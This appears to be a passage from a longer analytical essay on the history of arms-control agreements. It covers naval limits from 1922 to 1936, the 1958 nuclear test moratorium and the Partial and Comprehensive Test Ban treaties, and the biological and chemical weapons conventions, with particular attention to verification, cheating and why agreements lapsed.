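Hughes had also proposed limits on smaller warships. The United States and Britain would each have had 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers and 90,000 tons of submarines, with Japan at 60% of both figures. These limits failed because France would not accept a low ceiling on submarines, so Britain refused to limit the ships it needed to hunt them. The treaty restricted only the size of each cruiser, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. Navies could build as many as they liked, and they soon built cruisers of the maximum size.

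The powers agreed to stop building battleships but went on competing in the kinds of ship they had left out, and construction shifted to heavy cruisers and submarines. Arms Control Wonk calls the holiday "a fiction" because of this shift. That overstates the case, because the race continued on a smaller scale. A heavy cruiser was less than a third of the size of the largest permitted battleship and could not fight one on equal terms.

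The three largest naval powers took eight years to agree on limits for their smaller warships. France and Italy stayed away from the Geneva conference of 1927, where Britain, the United States and Japan could not agree on how to divide these ships. Britain wanted many light cruisers to protect its trade routes, while the United States wanted fewer, heavier ones that could cross the Pacific. The London treaty of 1930, negotiated after the stock market crash, limited the three countries' cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Japan received about 60% of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers, about 70% in light cruisers and destroyers, and equality in submarines. France and Italy signed the treaty but stayed outside these limits.

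Japan then found another gap in the rules. It had used up its allowance of heavy cruisers, so it built the Mogami class with fifteen 6.1-inch guns so that they counted as light cruisers under the treaty. Once the treaties had lapsed, it replaced those guns with 8-inch ones. Japan had thus prepared to exceed its heavy cruiser limit while breaking the rules only by understating the ships' weight.

Aircraft carriers turned out to matter more than cruisers. The Washington treaty limited them, but it allowed the United States and Britain 135,000 tons each and Japan 81,000 at a time when all three had hardly any carriers. It also let each navy convert two unwanted capital ships into carriers. The United States converted the *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and Japan converted the *Akagi* and *Kaga*. The American proposal of 1921 had not limited aircraft because navies could easily adapt commercial types,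 an early case of the dual-use problem.

In December 1941, aircraft from the carriers *Akagi* and *Kaga* took part in the attack on the American battleships at Pearl Harbor. Navies would probably have developed carriers without the treaty, though perhaps more slowly. The negotiators of 1922 could not have known that carriers, one of the substitutes they permitted, would prove more dangerous than battleships.

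### Japan's exit

The first article of the London treaty extended the battleship holiday to the end of 1936 (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*). The halt already had powerful opponents in Japan, where many naval officers considered the 60% ratio both dangerous and humiliating. In November 1930, a nationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi, whose government had accepted the London terms over the objections of the naval staff. The Japanese army seized Manchuria the following year.

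In 1934 Japan demanded the same naval limit as the United States and Britain, and both refused. Both countries had interests in the Atlantic as well as the Pacific, so a Japanese navy of equal size would have been much stronger than either in the waters around Japan. On 29 December Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington treaty, a move that Time reported the whole world had long expected. When the powers met again in London, the others still refused equality, and the Japanese delegation walked out in January 1936.

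A month later, mutinous soldiers murdered the finance minister, Takahashi Korekiyo. He had welcomed the Washington treaty as prime minister and was still resisting large increases in military spending.

The United States, Britain and France signed another London treaty in March 1936. It limited the size and guns of ships but not their numbers, and it required governments to announce their building plans in advance, according to the U.S. State Department's *Section II.—Naval clauses (Art. 181 to 197)*. The treaty could slow the development of bigger ships among states that accepted it, but it did not continue the halt in battleship building. Britain had already agreed to let Germany build a navy up to 35% of the strength of its own (Naval Gazing, 2019). The Washington treaty and the main limits of 1930 lapsed on 31 December 1936.

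### Fourteen years, or an unequal peace

The favourable reading is that the treaty kept the three largest navies from racing in their most expensive weapon for more than fourteen years. *The Washington Treaty era, 1919–1936* (O'Brien, 2017) calls the naval treaties "useful, if limited, exercises in arms restraint". The saving was real but is easy to overstate, because Congress was already reluctant to pay for Harding's fleet and between the wars did not even fund all the ships that the treaties allowed. Some of the ships that Hughes gave up might never have been finished. The treaty did, however, let all three governments cut at once, so that none had to go first.

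Critics later blamed the treaties for leaving the United States unprepared for war. Henry Stimson, who led the American delegation to London in 1930, answered that Congress and the president, with public support, had kept the navy from building more ships. The evidence favours him, because the American navy stayed below the treaty limits, and the limits can't explain that shortfall.

On the unfavourable reading, the treaty froze a ranking that Japan would never accept permanently. That reading explains the end of the holiday better than cheating does, since the other powers could see what Japan was doing. But the ratio was not obviously a bad deal for Japan. In an open race, the American economy could have produced a much larger advantage than five to three, and the limits on Pacific bases left Japan dominant in its own region. Katō understood this. The officers who prevailed in the 1930s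 valued the same terms differently because they wanted freedom to build and to expand in Asia.

Both readings are partly right. The ranking held as long as Japan's leaders preferred it to an arms race. By 1934 no ratio would have satisfied both sides, and better inspection would not have helped.

### The fixed term and the two-year notice

The treaty ran until at least 31 December 1936. A power could suspend its obligations in wartime but could not leave before then. Any one of the five powers could end the treaty for all of them, on that date or later, by giving two years' notice. Ending it on the earliest date required notice by 31 December 1934, and Japan gave notice on 29 December.

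The fixed term probably made the treaty easier to accept. Katō could present the 60% ratio at home as a temporary arrangement rather than a permanent rank. The delegates also settled within three months, which fits Fearon's argument that states bargain less stubbornly over a shorter deal. If one power gave notice to leave, the others were released too, so none risked being bound while a rival built freely. Finke (2026) rates the treaty a relative success in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a survey of how treaties end.

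The same clauses gave the treaty's opponents in Japan a date to work towards and a lawful way out. They also meant that the other four powers could not keep the treaty in force without Japan. A treaty with no end date might have made leaving politically harder, but Japan might not have signed it, and a government that had already seized Manchuria would hardly have kept it.

Britain, the United States and Japan waited for the building ban to expire before laying down new battleships, although simple game theory predicts that an agreement with a known end date will unravel early. Britain laid down two on 1 January 1937, the first day it was free to do so, and the United States and Japan followed later that year. A few months' head start on a ship that takes years to build was not worth an open breach of the treaty. The treaty did not restrict planning, however, and Japan spent the notice period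 designing the Yamato class, which became the largest battleships ever built.

The notice period also gave Japan's rivals two years to prepare, but the United States made little use of them. According to Arms Control Wonk, US building plans in 1936 did not aim to bring the navy up to treaty strength until 1942.

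## Nuclear testing: a moratorium that collapsed and a partial ban that lasted

In late 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped all nuclear testing without signing a treaty, and the halt lasted less than three years. In 1963 the same three governments signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. None of them is known to have tested a weapon in any of those environments since. The second halt lasted in large part because it covered much less than the first.

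### A halt without a treaty

Public demand for a halt to nuclear testing came from fear of fallout, the radioactive debris that an explosion in the open air spreads over long distances. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo was more than twice as powerful as expected, and its fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, count 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. American public support for a test ban rose from 20% in 1954 to 63% in 1957.

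Each government wanted the halt to begin once its own tests were done. The Soviet Union had just completed a series when it announced on 31 March 1958 that it would stop testing if the others did. The United States was about to begin a series, and President Eisenhower called the offer a gimmick and went ahead. Britain was still developing its hydrogen bomb. It would stop only from 31 October, when it expected to have finished, and only if the United States shared weapons information.

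On 22 August Eisenhower offered to stop testing for one year if the other two did the same, with talks on a permanent ban to open in Geneva on 31 October. CNA's study of Cold War negotiations, *Working with the Adversary* (2023), describes "many hurried tests" before the moratorium began. In September and October alone, the United States carried out at least 54 tests and the Soviet Union 14. With so many new results to study, all three could accept a year's pause.

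Eisenhower then extended the American halt to the end of 1959. He declared the United States free to resume testing after that, but promised to give notice first. The Soviet Union said it would not test unless the Western powers did. From January 1960 the moratorium consisted of little more than these statements.

France, which had never joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in the Algerian Sahara in February 1960 and three more by April 1961. The Soviet Union had promised not to test as long as the West didn't, and in August 1961 it used the French tests to justify resuming. They were probably more an excuse than a cause, because the Soviet Union had kept to the halt for 18 months after the first French test. But the three powers had never agreed on what would happen if a fourth country tested.

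### How the moratorium ended

The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume nuclear tests, and did so on 1 September. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, responded by proposing a ban on atmospheric tests. After three Soviet explosions, Kennedy ordered American underground testing to resume. In October the Soviet Union tested a 50-megaton bomb, the most powerful ever exploded. The United States and the Soviet Union tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

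There is no evidence that anyone cheated. A panel led by the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky found that the Soviet Union could have tested secretly during the halt, but that nothing suggested it had. The Soviet advantage came from preparation, which the moratorium did not forbid. A group of American scientists under Hans Bethe studied the new tests and concluded that Soviet laboratories had probably worked at full capacity throughout the halt. They thought preparations for the series had probably begun before March 1961. American weapons laboratories had been relatively inactive.

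The United States therefore knew about the Soviet breakout at once but could not answer it in kind for almost eight months. It tested underground on 15 September but did not test in the atmosphere until 25 April 1962. The delay d in the condition for a lasting halt covers both detection and response, and here nearly all of it was response time.

Khrushchev was under pressure from his military and in the middle of a crisis over Berlin. His negotiator, Semyon Tsarapkin, gave another reason when he said the Soviet Union could not let the United States keep its lead in weapons development. Between 1951 and 1958 the Americans had carried out 166 atmospheric tests and the Soviets 82. Like the naval ratio that Japan resented, the moratorium had frozen a ranking that the weaker side wanted to change.

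American support for the halt was weakening too. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to resume testing, and a panel of experts advised Kennedy to do so if the Geneva talks made no timely progress. The moratorium might not have lasted much longer even if Khrushchev had waited.

### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

The Geneva talks were meant to replace the moratorium with a treaty, but the two sides could not agree on how to verify a ban on underground tests. Discussions of verification had begun well in July 1958, when scientists from eight countries, on both sides of the Cold War, met in Geneva to work out how to detect nuclear explosions. A test in the atmosphere can be detected by its sound waves, radio pulse and radioactive debris that drifts across borders, but a well-contained underground test may be detectable at a distance only by the ground shaking it causes.

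An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so every seismograph should first record a push away from the source. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, so some stations first record a push and others a pull. Depth also helps tell the two apart, because many earthquakes start far deeper than anyone can drill. Seismologists later found that an explosion produces weaker surface waves than an earthquake whose waves through the Earth's interior are equally strong. All these signs are harder to read in a small event, because background noise can hide the first movement.

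The Americans wanted about 650 monitoring posts and the Soviets 100 to 110. They agreed on about 170. The experts concluded that this network could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton (the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT) and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. The Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons. But the experts' report did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide when inspectors could visit a suspicious site.

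The technical agreement broke down within months. In early 1959 American officials told the Soviets that, based on data from recent underground tests, they now believed the network would be reliable only down to about 20 kilotons. They wanted more posts, including some on Soviet territory. The Soviets suspected that the Americans had falsified the data. Burr and Montford note that the new American information turned out to be wrong, and that the original report had not understated the problem as badly as critics thought.

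A second problem was deliberate concealment. In March 1958, before the moratorium, the Ad Hoc Working Group on the Technical Feasibility of a Cessation of Nuclear Testing (1958) sent the White House a report with an appendix by Harold Brown and Bethe on hiding underground tests. In 1959, analysts at the Livermore weapons laboratory and the RAND Corporation calculated how well a large cavity could muffle a blast, an effect seismologists call decoupling. A bomb packed tightly in rock crushes the rock around it and sends out a strong seismic wave. In a big enough cavity, the hot gas spreads out first and presses on the walls too weakly to crush them, so the wave is much smaller.

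The analysts concluded that a 300-kiloton explosion in a large enough cavity could look like a one-kiloton explosion. Bethe, who favoured a ban, largely confirmed the theory. Hiding a large test this way would be very hard in practice, because the volume of the cavity has to grow in proportion to the yield. If one kiloton needs a cavity about 50 metres across, a common estimate for salt, 20 kilotons needs one about 136 metres across. The cheater would have to excavate it and dispose of the rock or salt unnoticed. In 1966 the United States tried the method with a small nuclear device in a salt cavity in Mississippi and reduced the signal by a factor of about 70. That was far less than 300, but enough to hide a small test from the instruments of the time.

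### The number of inspections

Since seismographs could not identify every event, the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. In 1959 Macmillan proposed that each country accept a fixed number of visits a year. The two sides then argued over the number for four years.

| Period | Annual inspections sought by Washington | Annual inspections acceptable to Moscow |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 to early 1961 | About 20 | 3 |
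| May 1961, in a private message | 15 | 3 |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| Early 1963 | Kennedy would consider 5 or 6 | 3, then none |

The American figure of 20 came from a plan to inspect a fifth of the unidentified seismic events on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 such events a year. If inspectors chose among them at random, three visits would have a 3% chance of reaching the site of a single secret test, and 20 visits would have a 20% chance. But a weapons programme usually needs several tests. If ten of the 100 events were secret tests, three visits would have a 27% chance of reaching at least one. Five visits would have a 42% chance, eight a 58% chance and 20 a 90% chance.

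Inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious events, though another American panel warned that they might find nothing even at the right place. On these figures, 20 visits would have deterred cheating much better than three. The final gap, between three visits and five or six, mattered much less.

The two sides had come closest to a deal in the spring of 1960. They agreed in outline to ban all tests except small underground ones, which a further moratorium would cover. They still had to settle the inspection quota and the length of the moratorium, which the Soviets wanted to last four or five years and the Americans and British about one. Eisenhower and Khrushchev might have settled both points at a summit in Paris that May, but the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory on 1 May, and the summit collapsed.

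A misunderstanding did further damage in late 1962. The American negotiator Arthur Dean discussed the inspection quota with a Soviet deputy foreign minister without an interpreter. According to the State Department, the Soviets believed that Dean had offered two to four inspections, while Dean maintained that he had said eight to ten. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy accepting the lower figure, then learned that it was not the American position. He already regarded three inspections as a large concession.

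Khrushchev also had a military reason to keep inspectors out. He wrote in his memoirs that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". His fear that inspection would serve a purpose other than checking compliance had some basis, since Eisenhower valued it partly as a way to open up Soviet society. This was another case of the transparency-security trade-off, which better seismographs could ease only by reducing the number of visits needed.

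### The treaty that left underground tests legal

The Partial Test Ban Treaty avoided the dispute by banning only tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory. When talks opened in Moscow on 15 July 1963, Khrushchev ruled out inspections altogether, so the negotiators dropped underground tests from the ban. They finished the text in ten days. The three governments signed it on 5 August, and it took effect on 10 October.

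Eisenhower had already proposed an atmospheric ban in April 1959, and Khrushchev had rejected it as a "dishonest deal". The terms were also awkward for Moscow, because they still allowed underground tests, and by 1962 the United States had carried out 89 of these and the Soviet Union only two. The main change was political. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both leaders, and Khrushchev was quarrelling with China, which denounced the treaty as a fraud meant to keep it from getting the bomb. The American negotiator, Averell Harriman, thought Khrushchev wanted to isolate the Chinese.

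France also refused to sign. An early Soviet draft would have let France block the treaty by staying out, because it made French participation a condition for the treaty to take effect. Harriman had that condition removed.

The American Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, after Kennedy had won over the Joint Chiefs. They had set four conditions, including a vigorous underground testing programme and a continued readiness to resume atmospheric tests. This readiness addressed the weakness the Soviet Union had exploited in 1961. If the Soviet Union suddenly resumed testing again, the United States expected to be able to respond much sooner.

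The treaty also gave its parties little reason to cheat, because underground testing gave them most of what they wanted. In the earlier numerical example, cheating earned 5 and restraint earned 3, and a halt survived a detection delay of six periods. If a secret atmospheric test raises the payoff only to 3.2, the halt survives a delay of 22 periods. In reality, detection would probably have taken days or weeks. The treaty has no expiry date, although a party may leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. None of the three has done so.

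### More tests and less fallout

The treaty did not slow the arms race much, if at all. The United States carried out 385 weapons tests in the decade from 1963 to 1972, up from 268 in the decade before. The Soviet total fell from 218 to 157, because Soviet engineers could not match the American pace underground. Worldwide, tests averaged about 28 a year from 1945 until the treaty was signed, and about 44 a year in the following decade.

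The treaty did reduce fallout. Radioactivity in the atmosphere peaked after the tests of the early 1960s and then fell substantially. Burr and Montford call the treaty a significant public health success, and cite an official American estimate that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States. But some underground tests leaked, and France and China continued to test above ground. In the 1960s and 1970s, France carried out 50 atmospheric tests and China carried out 22. France stopped in 1974 and China in 1980, and no country has openly tested in the atmosphere since.

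Critics argue that by dealing with fallout, the treaty removed the public pressure that might have produced a full ban. This is plausible, since most people objected more to radioactive fallout in milk than to new warhead designs. Burr and Montford also argue that the treaty made underground testing routine and so helped the superpowers develop new weapons. The Joint Chiefs had made underground testing a condition of their support for the treaty.

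But a full ban was probably not available in 1963. Khrushchev refused to allow any inspections, and many senators would not accept a ban without them. Strong public pressure since 1957 had also failed to produce a ban. A few more years of fallout might have forced a compromise, but people would have breathed and eaten that fallout in the meantime.

### The comprehensive treaty and the voluntary halts

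Washington and Moscow took a small step towards limiting underground tests in 1974 by signing a treaty that capped them at 150 kilotons. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* describes how the treaty was still held up in the Senate in the Reagan years, amid arguments over Soviet cheating. These arguments arose partly because the rock under the main Soviet test site carried seismic waves better than the rock in Nevada, so a Soviet explosion looked larger than an American one of the same yield. In 1988 each government let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site, and both ratified the treaty in 1990.

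In August 1985, Mikhail Gorbachev began a unilateral moratorium on Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to join. Reagan refused, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. Such halts became easier to keep after the Cold War. The Soviet Union tested for the last time in 1990, Britain in 1991, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, bans every nuclear explosion, however small, but permits experiments that do not start a self-sustaining chain reaction. To take effect, it needs ratification by 44 named states, all of which had nuclear power or research reactors when diplomats negotiated it. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that 179 states are now parties, but nine of the 44 are not. The United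 States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed without ratifying, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023, saying it wanted to match the American position.

The list of 44 states was meant to ensure that no important state would be bound while a rival stayed free. In practice it gave each state on the list a veto, and after 30 years the comprehensive treaty is still not in force. The negotiators of 1963 had avoided this problem by dropping the requirement that France join, and their treaty was in force within ten weeks.

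Its monitoring network works anyway. The plan provides for 321 stations. Of these, 170 are seismic, close to the number the Geneva experts recommended in 1958. The others detect sound waves in the sea and the air or sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. The network and its predecessors detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017. Robert Floyd, the head of the treaty's organisation, counts fewer than 12 tests worldwide in the past three decades, compared with more than 2,000 since 1945.

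The voluntary halts have therefore lasted ten times as long as the moratorium of 1958, with no treaty in force. Better monitoring is one reason, but the payoffs have changed too. In 1961 both superpowers had new bomb designs to try. Today the United States has data from more than 1,000 past tests and can maintain its weapons with computer simulations and laboratory experiments. China has carried out only about 45 tests and might learn more from new ones. Specialists warn in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) that if the United States resumed full tests, others would follow and could catch up. A country with such a lead should prefer not to test as long as its rivals don't, as in an assurance game. China's restraint is harder to explain this way, and may be due more to the political consequences of testing than to a lack of interest.

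### Nuclear testing since October 2025

On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had told the Department of War to begin nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with rival powers. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, note that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests warheads, and that some people took the order to mean missile tests. Russia responded by threatening to resume testing.

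American officials have since clarified what kind of testing they mean, but they have not settled on a plan. In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that the United States would match secret low-yield tests by China and Russia, not return to huge explosions in the atmosphere (Tandon (2026), in *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*). In March his superior, Thomas DiNanno, told senators that there was no decision on what a testing programme would look like, though he did not rule out underground explosions (Reuters' *State Dept* (2026)). None of the three countries has announced a nuclear explosion since.

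The American case rests largely on one event. Yeaw said instruments in Kazakhstan had recorded an explosion of magnitude 2.75 in China on 22 June 2020, and that a large underground cavity had probably muffled it. China called the charge "outright lies". The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found no conclusive evidence of an explosion and saw no unusual activity in satellite images of China's test site. Floyd said his organisation had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test, but its network can identify only explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more.

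The public evidence does not settle the matter. By the usual formulas, a magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to about ten tonnes of TNT exploded in solid rock. With strong muffling, the true yield could have been several hundred tonnes. That is far smaller than the 20-kilotonne tests that worried American officials in 1959, but Yeaw argues that weapons designers learn something even from small tests. He said the comprehensive treaty was a "fig leaf" if its monitors could not detect such tests.

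On 30 September 2026 the NNSA, the agency that maintains American warheads, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve US detection of low-yield nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). Trevithick (2026) reports in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that the experiment imitated the method China is accused of using to muffle a nuclear test.

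Sputnik's *US to Return to Nuclear Tests on Equal Basis, Without Atmospheric Explosions* (2026) quotes Yeaw as saying that future talks on strategic stability might cover testing and ways to verify restraint. The comprehensive treaty already provides for inspectors to visit a suspicious site, which was one of Hillary Clinton's arguments for ratification when she was secretary of state, according to a National Security Archive collection on the test ban. But those inspections can begin only once the treaty is in force, and neither the United States nor China has ratified it.

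## Biological and chemical weapons: one ban without inspection, one with it

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 each ban a whole class of weapon. Neither has an end date, and nearly every state has joined both. The chemical treaty has a permanent inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), with about 500 staff. The biological treaty has no inspectors at all. In 2022 its support office had three employees, according to Revill, Borrie and Lennane (2022), in *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?*

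### The American renunciation of 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever other countries did, and confine its biological research to defence, such as immunisation. The country destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. In the same statement Nixon promised not to use lethal chemical weapons first, but he kept the chemical arsenal for retaliation.

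Nixon said that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". They also added little to an arsenal that already included nuclear weapons, since a disease takes days to act and may spread to the attacker's own side. His speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying in private that the United States would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had also argued to the White House that a superpower had more to lose from the spread of biological weapons than to gain by owning them. They might become cheap, so if the Americans kept developing them, poorer countries could copy the results and threaten American cities.

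If that reasoning was right, the United States was better off stopping whether or not its rivals did, so it needed no treaty or inspectors first. Its situation would then have been neither a prisoner's dilemma nor an assurance game.

### A ban without inspectors

Diplomats had always negotiated over chemical and biological weapons together until Britain, which no longer had a biological programme of its own, proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons. The Soviet Union opposed the idea at first but accepted it in 1971. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the final American-Soviet text dropped the British draft's ban on research and its provision for on-site verification. The Soviet Union did not accept inspectors on its territory for any arms control purpose until the second half of the 1980s. The United States had already given up its biological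 weapons and had little reason to hold up the treaty over inspections.

The convention bans making, stockpiling and acquiring biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. A laboratory may therefore keep a dangerous microbe to develop a vaccine against it. A party that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any investigation of itself.

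### What the Soviet Union did after signing

The Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the convention in April 1972. The whole programme became illegal when the treaty took effect in March 1975. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities for research, development and production. Some belonged to the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, and many to Biopreparat, which the state had set up as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. At least seven plants were ready to start mass production if the government expected a major war.

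Western governments knew little about this for most of two decades. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, where the army had a biological facility. American officials suspected a leak, but the Soviet government blamed infected meat, and no inspector had the right to check. In the standard history of the programme, summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe American intelligence as meagre and often doubtful in the 1970s, and only a little better in the 1980s.

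The secret came out because the director of one of the main laboratories defected to Britain in October 1989. The British and American governments asked Moscow in March 1990 to end the programme and raised it as many as fifteen more times by July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme but repeatedly denied it while concluding major treaties on other weapons. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted that it had existed and promised to close it.

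Yeltsin's promise led to a brief experiment with inspection. In September 1992 Russia agreed to open its biological sites to British and American visitors. A British minister told Parliament that officials had visited four Russian facilities, in October 1993 and January 1994. Talks on access to the military laboratories continued until 1996 but failed. Western aid programmes later gave outsiders access to many of the former civilian institutes, where they found legitimate work under way. The three main military sites are still closed to outsiders, and Russia now says that it never had an offensive programme.

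Detection alone made the delay d in the condition for a lasting halt more than fourteen years, counting from the day the treaty came into force. Surprisingly, the treaty survived. When the United States learned of the Soviet programme, it did not restart its own, because it still didn't want the weapons. Its lack of interest preserved the ban, but also meant that the Soviet Union had never faced the threat of a renewed race.

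### How the chemical inspectors work

Negotiators finished the chemical convention after the Cold War ended and Iraq's defeat in 1991 had drawn attention to its weapons. It took effect in April 1997. Each member has to declare any chemical weapons it owns and any factories that have made them, and destroy them while inspectors watch. It must also declare civilian plants that make or use certain chemicals. The treaty sorts these chemicals into three lists, according to how useful they are for weapons and how widely industry needs them.

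On routine visits, inspectors compare a plant's equipment and records with what its government declared, usually after a few days' notice. They carry out about 240 industrial inspections a year among roughly 5,000 plants, which averages to one inspection per plant about every twenty years, though they inspect plants handling the most dangerous chemicals much more often. Coverage of the weapons themselves was far better, since inspectors watched their destruction.

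Under the chemical treaty, a government that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not, and the accused state can't refuse. The OPCW's 41-member executive council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within twelve hours. Under the biological treaty, a single veto in the Security Council can stop a complaint. Chemical inspectors may arrive on twelve hours' notice. They may have to wait until five days after that notice to enter the buildings, but they can watch the exits in the meantime.

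The treaty also gives companies and armies ways to protect their secrets. Under its rules on "managed access", a site may cover equipment, remove papers and shut down computers unrelated to chemical weapons. It can let inspectors see a random selection of rooms instead of all of them. It must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is hiding nothing illegal. Inspectors can set their analytical instruments to report only chemicals relevant to the treaty, so a company need not reveal the rest of its recipe. These rules come close to an inspection that reveals only whether a country is complying, which would remove the trade-off between transparency and security in Coe and Vaynman's model.

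Eight states declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, 94% of it held by Russia (about 40,000 tonnes) and the United States (about 27,800 tonnes). India's declaration of about 1,000 tonnes in 1997 was a surprise, because it had agreed with Pakistan in 1992 never to make or acquire chemical weapons. The treaty set a deadline of 2007, with extensions possible to 2012, but Russia and the United States missed even the extended deadline. Russia finished in September 2017. The United States destroyed its last declared weapon on 7 July 2023, after long arguments at home over cost and the safety of the disposal plants. The treaty survived this eleven-year delay because inspectors could see that the stockpile was shrinking and that nobody was adding to it.

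### Syria and the nerve-agent poisonings

Syria joined the convention in 2013 under threat of attack. That August, rockets carrying a nerve agent killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States prepared to bomb Syria, then agreed with Russia that Bashar al-Assad's government would give up its chemical weapons instead. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes, and although the country was in the middle of a civil war, all of it had been shipped abroad for destruction by June 2014.

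But Assad had not declared everything. OPCW experts kept finding gaps in Syria's account of its programme, and chemical attacks continued. A nerve agent attack in Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people in 2017. Many of the other attacks used chlorine, which any country may own for purposes such as treating water.

The inspectorate could establish that someone had used a chemical weapon, but at first it had no mandate to say who. A joint investigation with the United Nations named the Syrian government, but Russia vetoed the investigation's renewal in November 2017. The OPCW's members then voted by 82 to 24 in June 2018 to let the organisation assign blame itself, and its investigators have since held the Syrian air force responsible for several attacks. In 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights. This was a mild penalty, but harsher ones depended on the Security Council, where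 Russia protected Assad, or on missile strikes by the United States, Britain and France.

Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government has let inspectors into places that he never declared. In Libya, the government that replaced Muammar Gaddafi in 2011 declared chemical shells that he had hidden. In both countries, inspectors had verified the destruction of what the regime admitted to owning, but much of the rest became known only after the regime was gone.

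Russia's case is harder to resolve. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok nerve agent. Soviet scientists had developed this group of agents. A local woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died after handling the discarded container. In 2019 the treaty's members added such agents to its lists of controlled chemicals. In August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill from a poison of the same group. OPCW laboratories confirmed the British and German findings about the substances. Russia denied involvement in both cases.

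No member has ever demanded a challenge inspection, in Russia or anywhere else. A poisoning needs only a tiny amount of a chemical, which a state could move or destroy before inspectors arrived, and a report that found nothing would have helped Russia. The inspectors could contradict a false story about what had happened in Salisbury, but they had little chance of finding the laboratory that made the poison. Still, a hidden supply for assassinations is a much smaller military danger than the 40,000 tonnes that Russia had destroyed.

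### The biological protocol and its collapse in 2001

The events that helped produce the chemical convention also led governments to try to add inspections to the biological one. Between 1991 and 1993, experts examined 21 possible measures and concluded that some, used together, would help, though the technology had shortcomings. From 1995 to 2001, negotiators held 24 sessions on a legally binding protocol. The last full draft still had more than 1,000 disputed passages, so the chairman, Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, wrote a compromise text.

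The United States rejected the proposed inspection protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention in July 2001. American officials said it would not catch cheats but would put biodefence secrets and companies' confidential information at risk. Revill and colleagues note that the drug and biotechnology industries feared it would lead to the theft of their trade secrets. They quote Nikita Smidovich, a former UN weapons inspector in Iraq, who thought that chemical companies had accepted inspection partly out of "historical guilt" over their role in chemical weapons, a guilt that biotechnology companies did not share.

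The technical objection was serious. A chemical arsenal has to exist in tonnes before it matters in a war, so inspectors have something to count, but a state can run a biological programme from a few ordinary-looking laboratories and delay large-scale production until it needs the weapons. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, reports that some specialists increasingly doubt that true verification is possible, because the same equipment and processes are used for both medicine and weapons.

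Inspection could burden honest states without catching cheats. Suppose, for illustration, that inspectors visit 200 laboratories, one of which secretly works on weapons. They have a 50% chance of suspecting the guilty one, and they wrongly suspect 5% of the others. On average they will suspect about ten innocent laboratories, and any given suspect will have about a 5% chance of being guilty. If the guilty laboratory isn't a declared site, routine visits won't find it.

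Supporters of the protocol replied that inspection doesn't have to be certain to be useful. The risk of a visit would force a cheat to keep weapons work out of ordinary institutes, which costs money and leaves fewer innocent explanations if anyone finds it. The Soviet programme would have been awkward to hide from such visits, since dozens of its institutes were disguised as civilian ones. In Iraq, persistent UN inspectors had gathered enough evidence by July 1995, partly from import records, to make the government admit that it had run an offensive biological programme. Even then, Iraq was still hiding the finished weapons, and the inspectors had powers that the Security Council had imposed on a defeated country and that no sovereign state would have accepted under the protocol.

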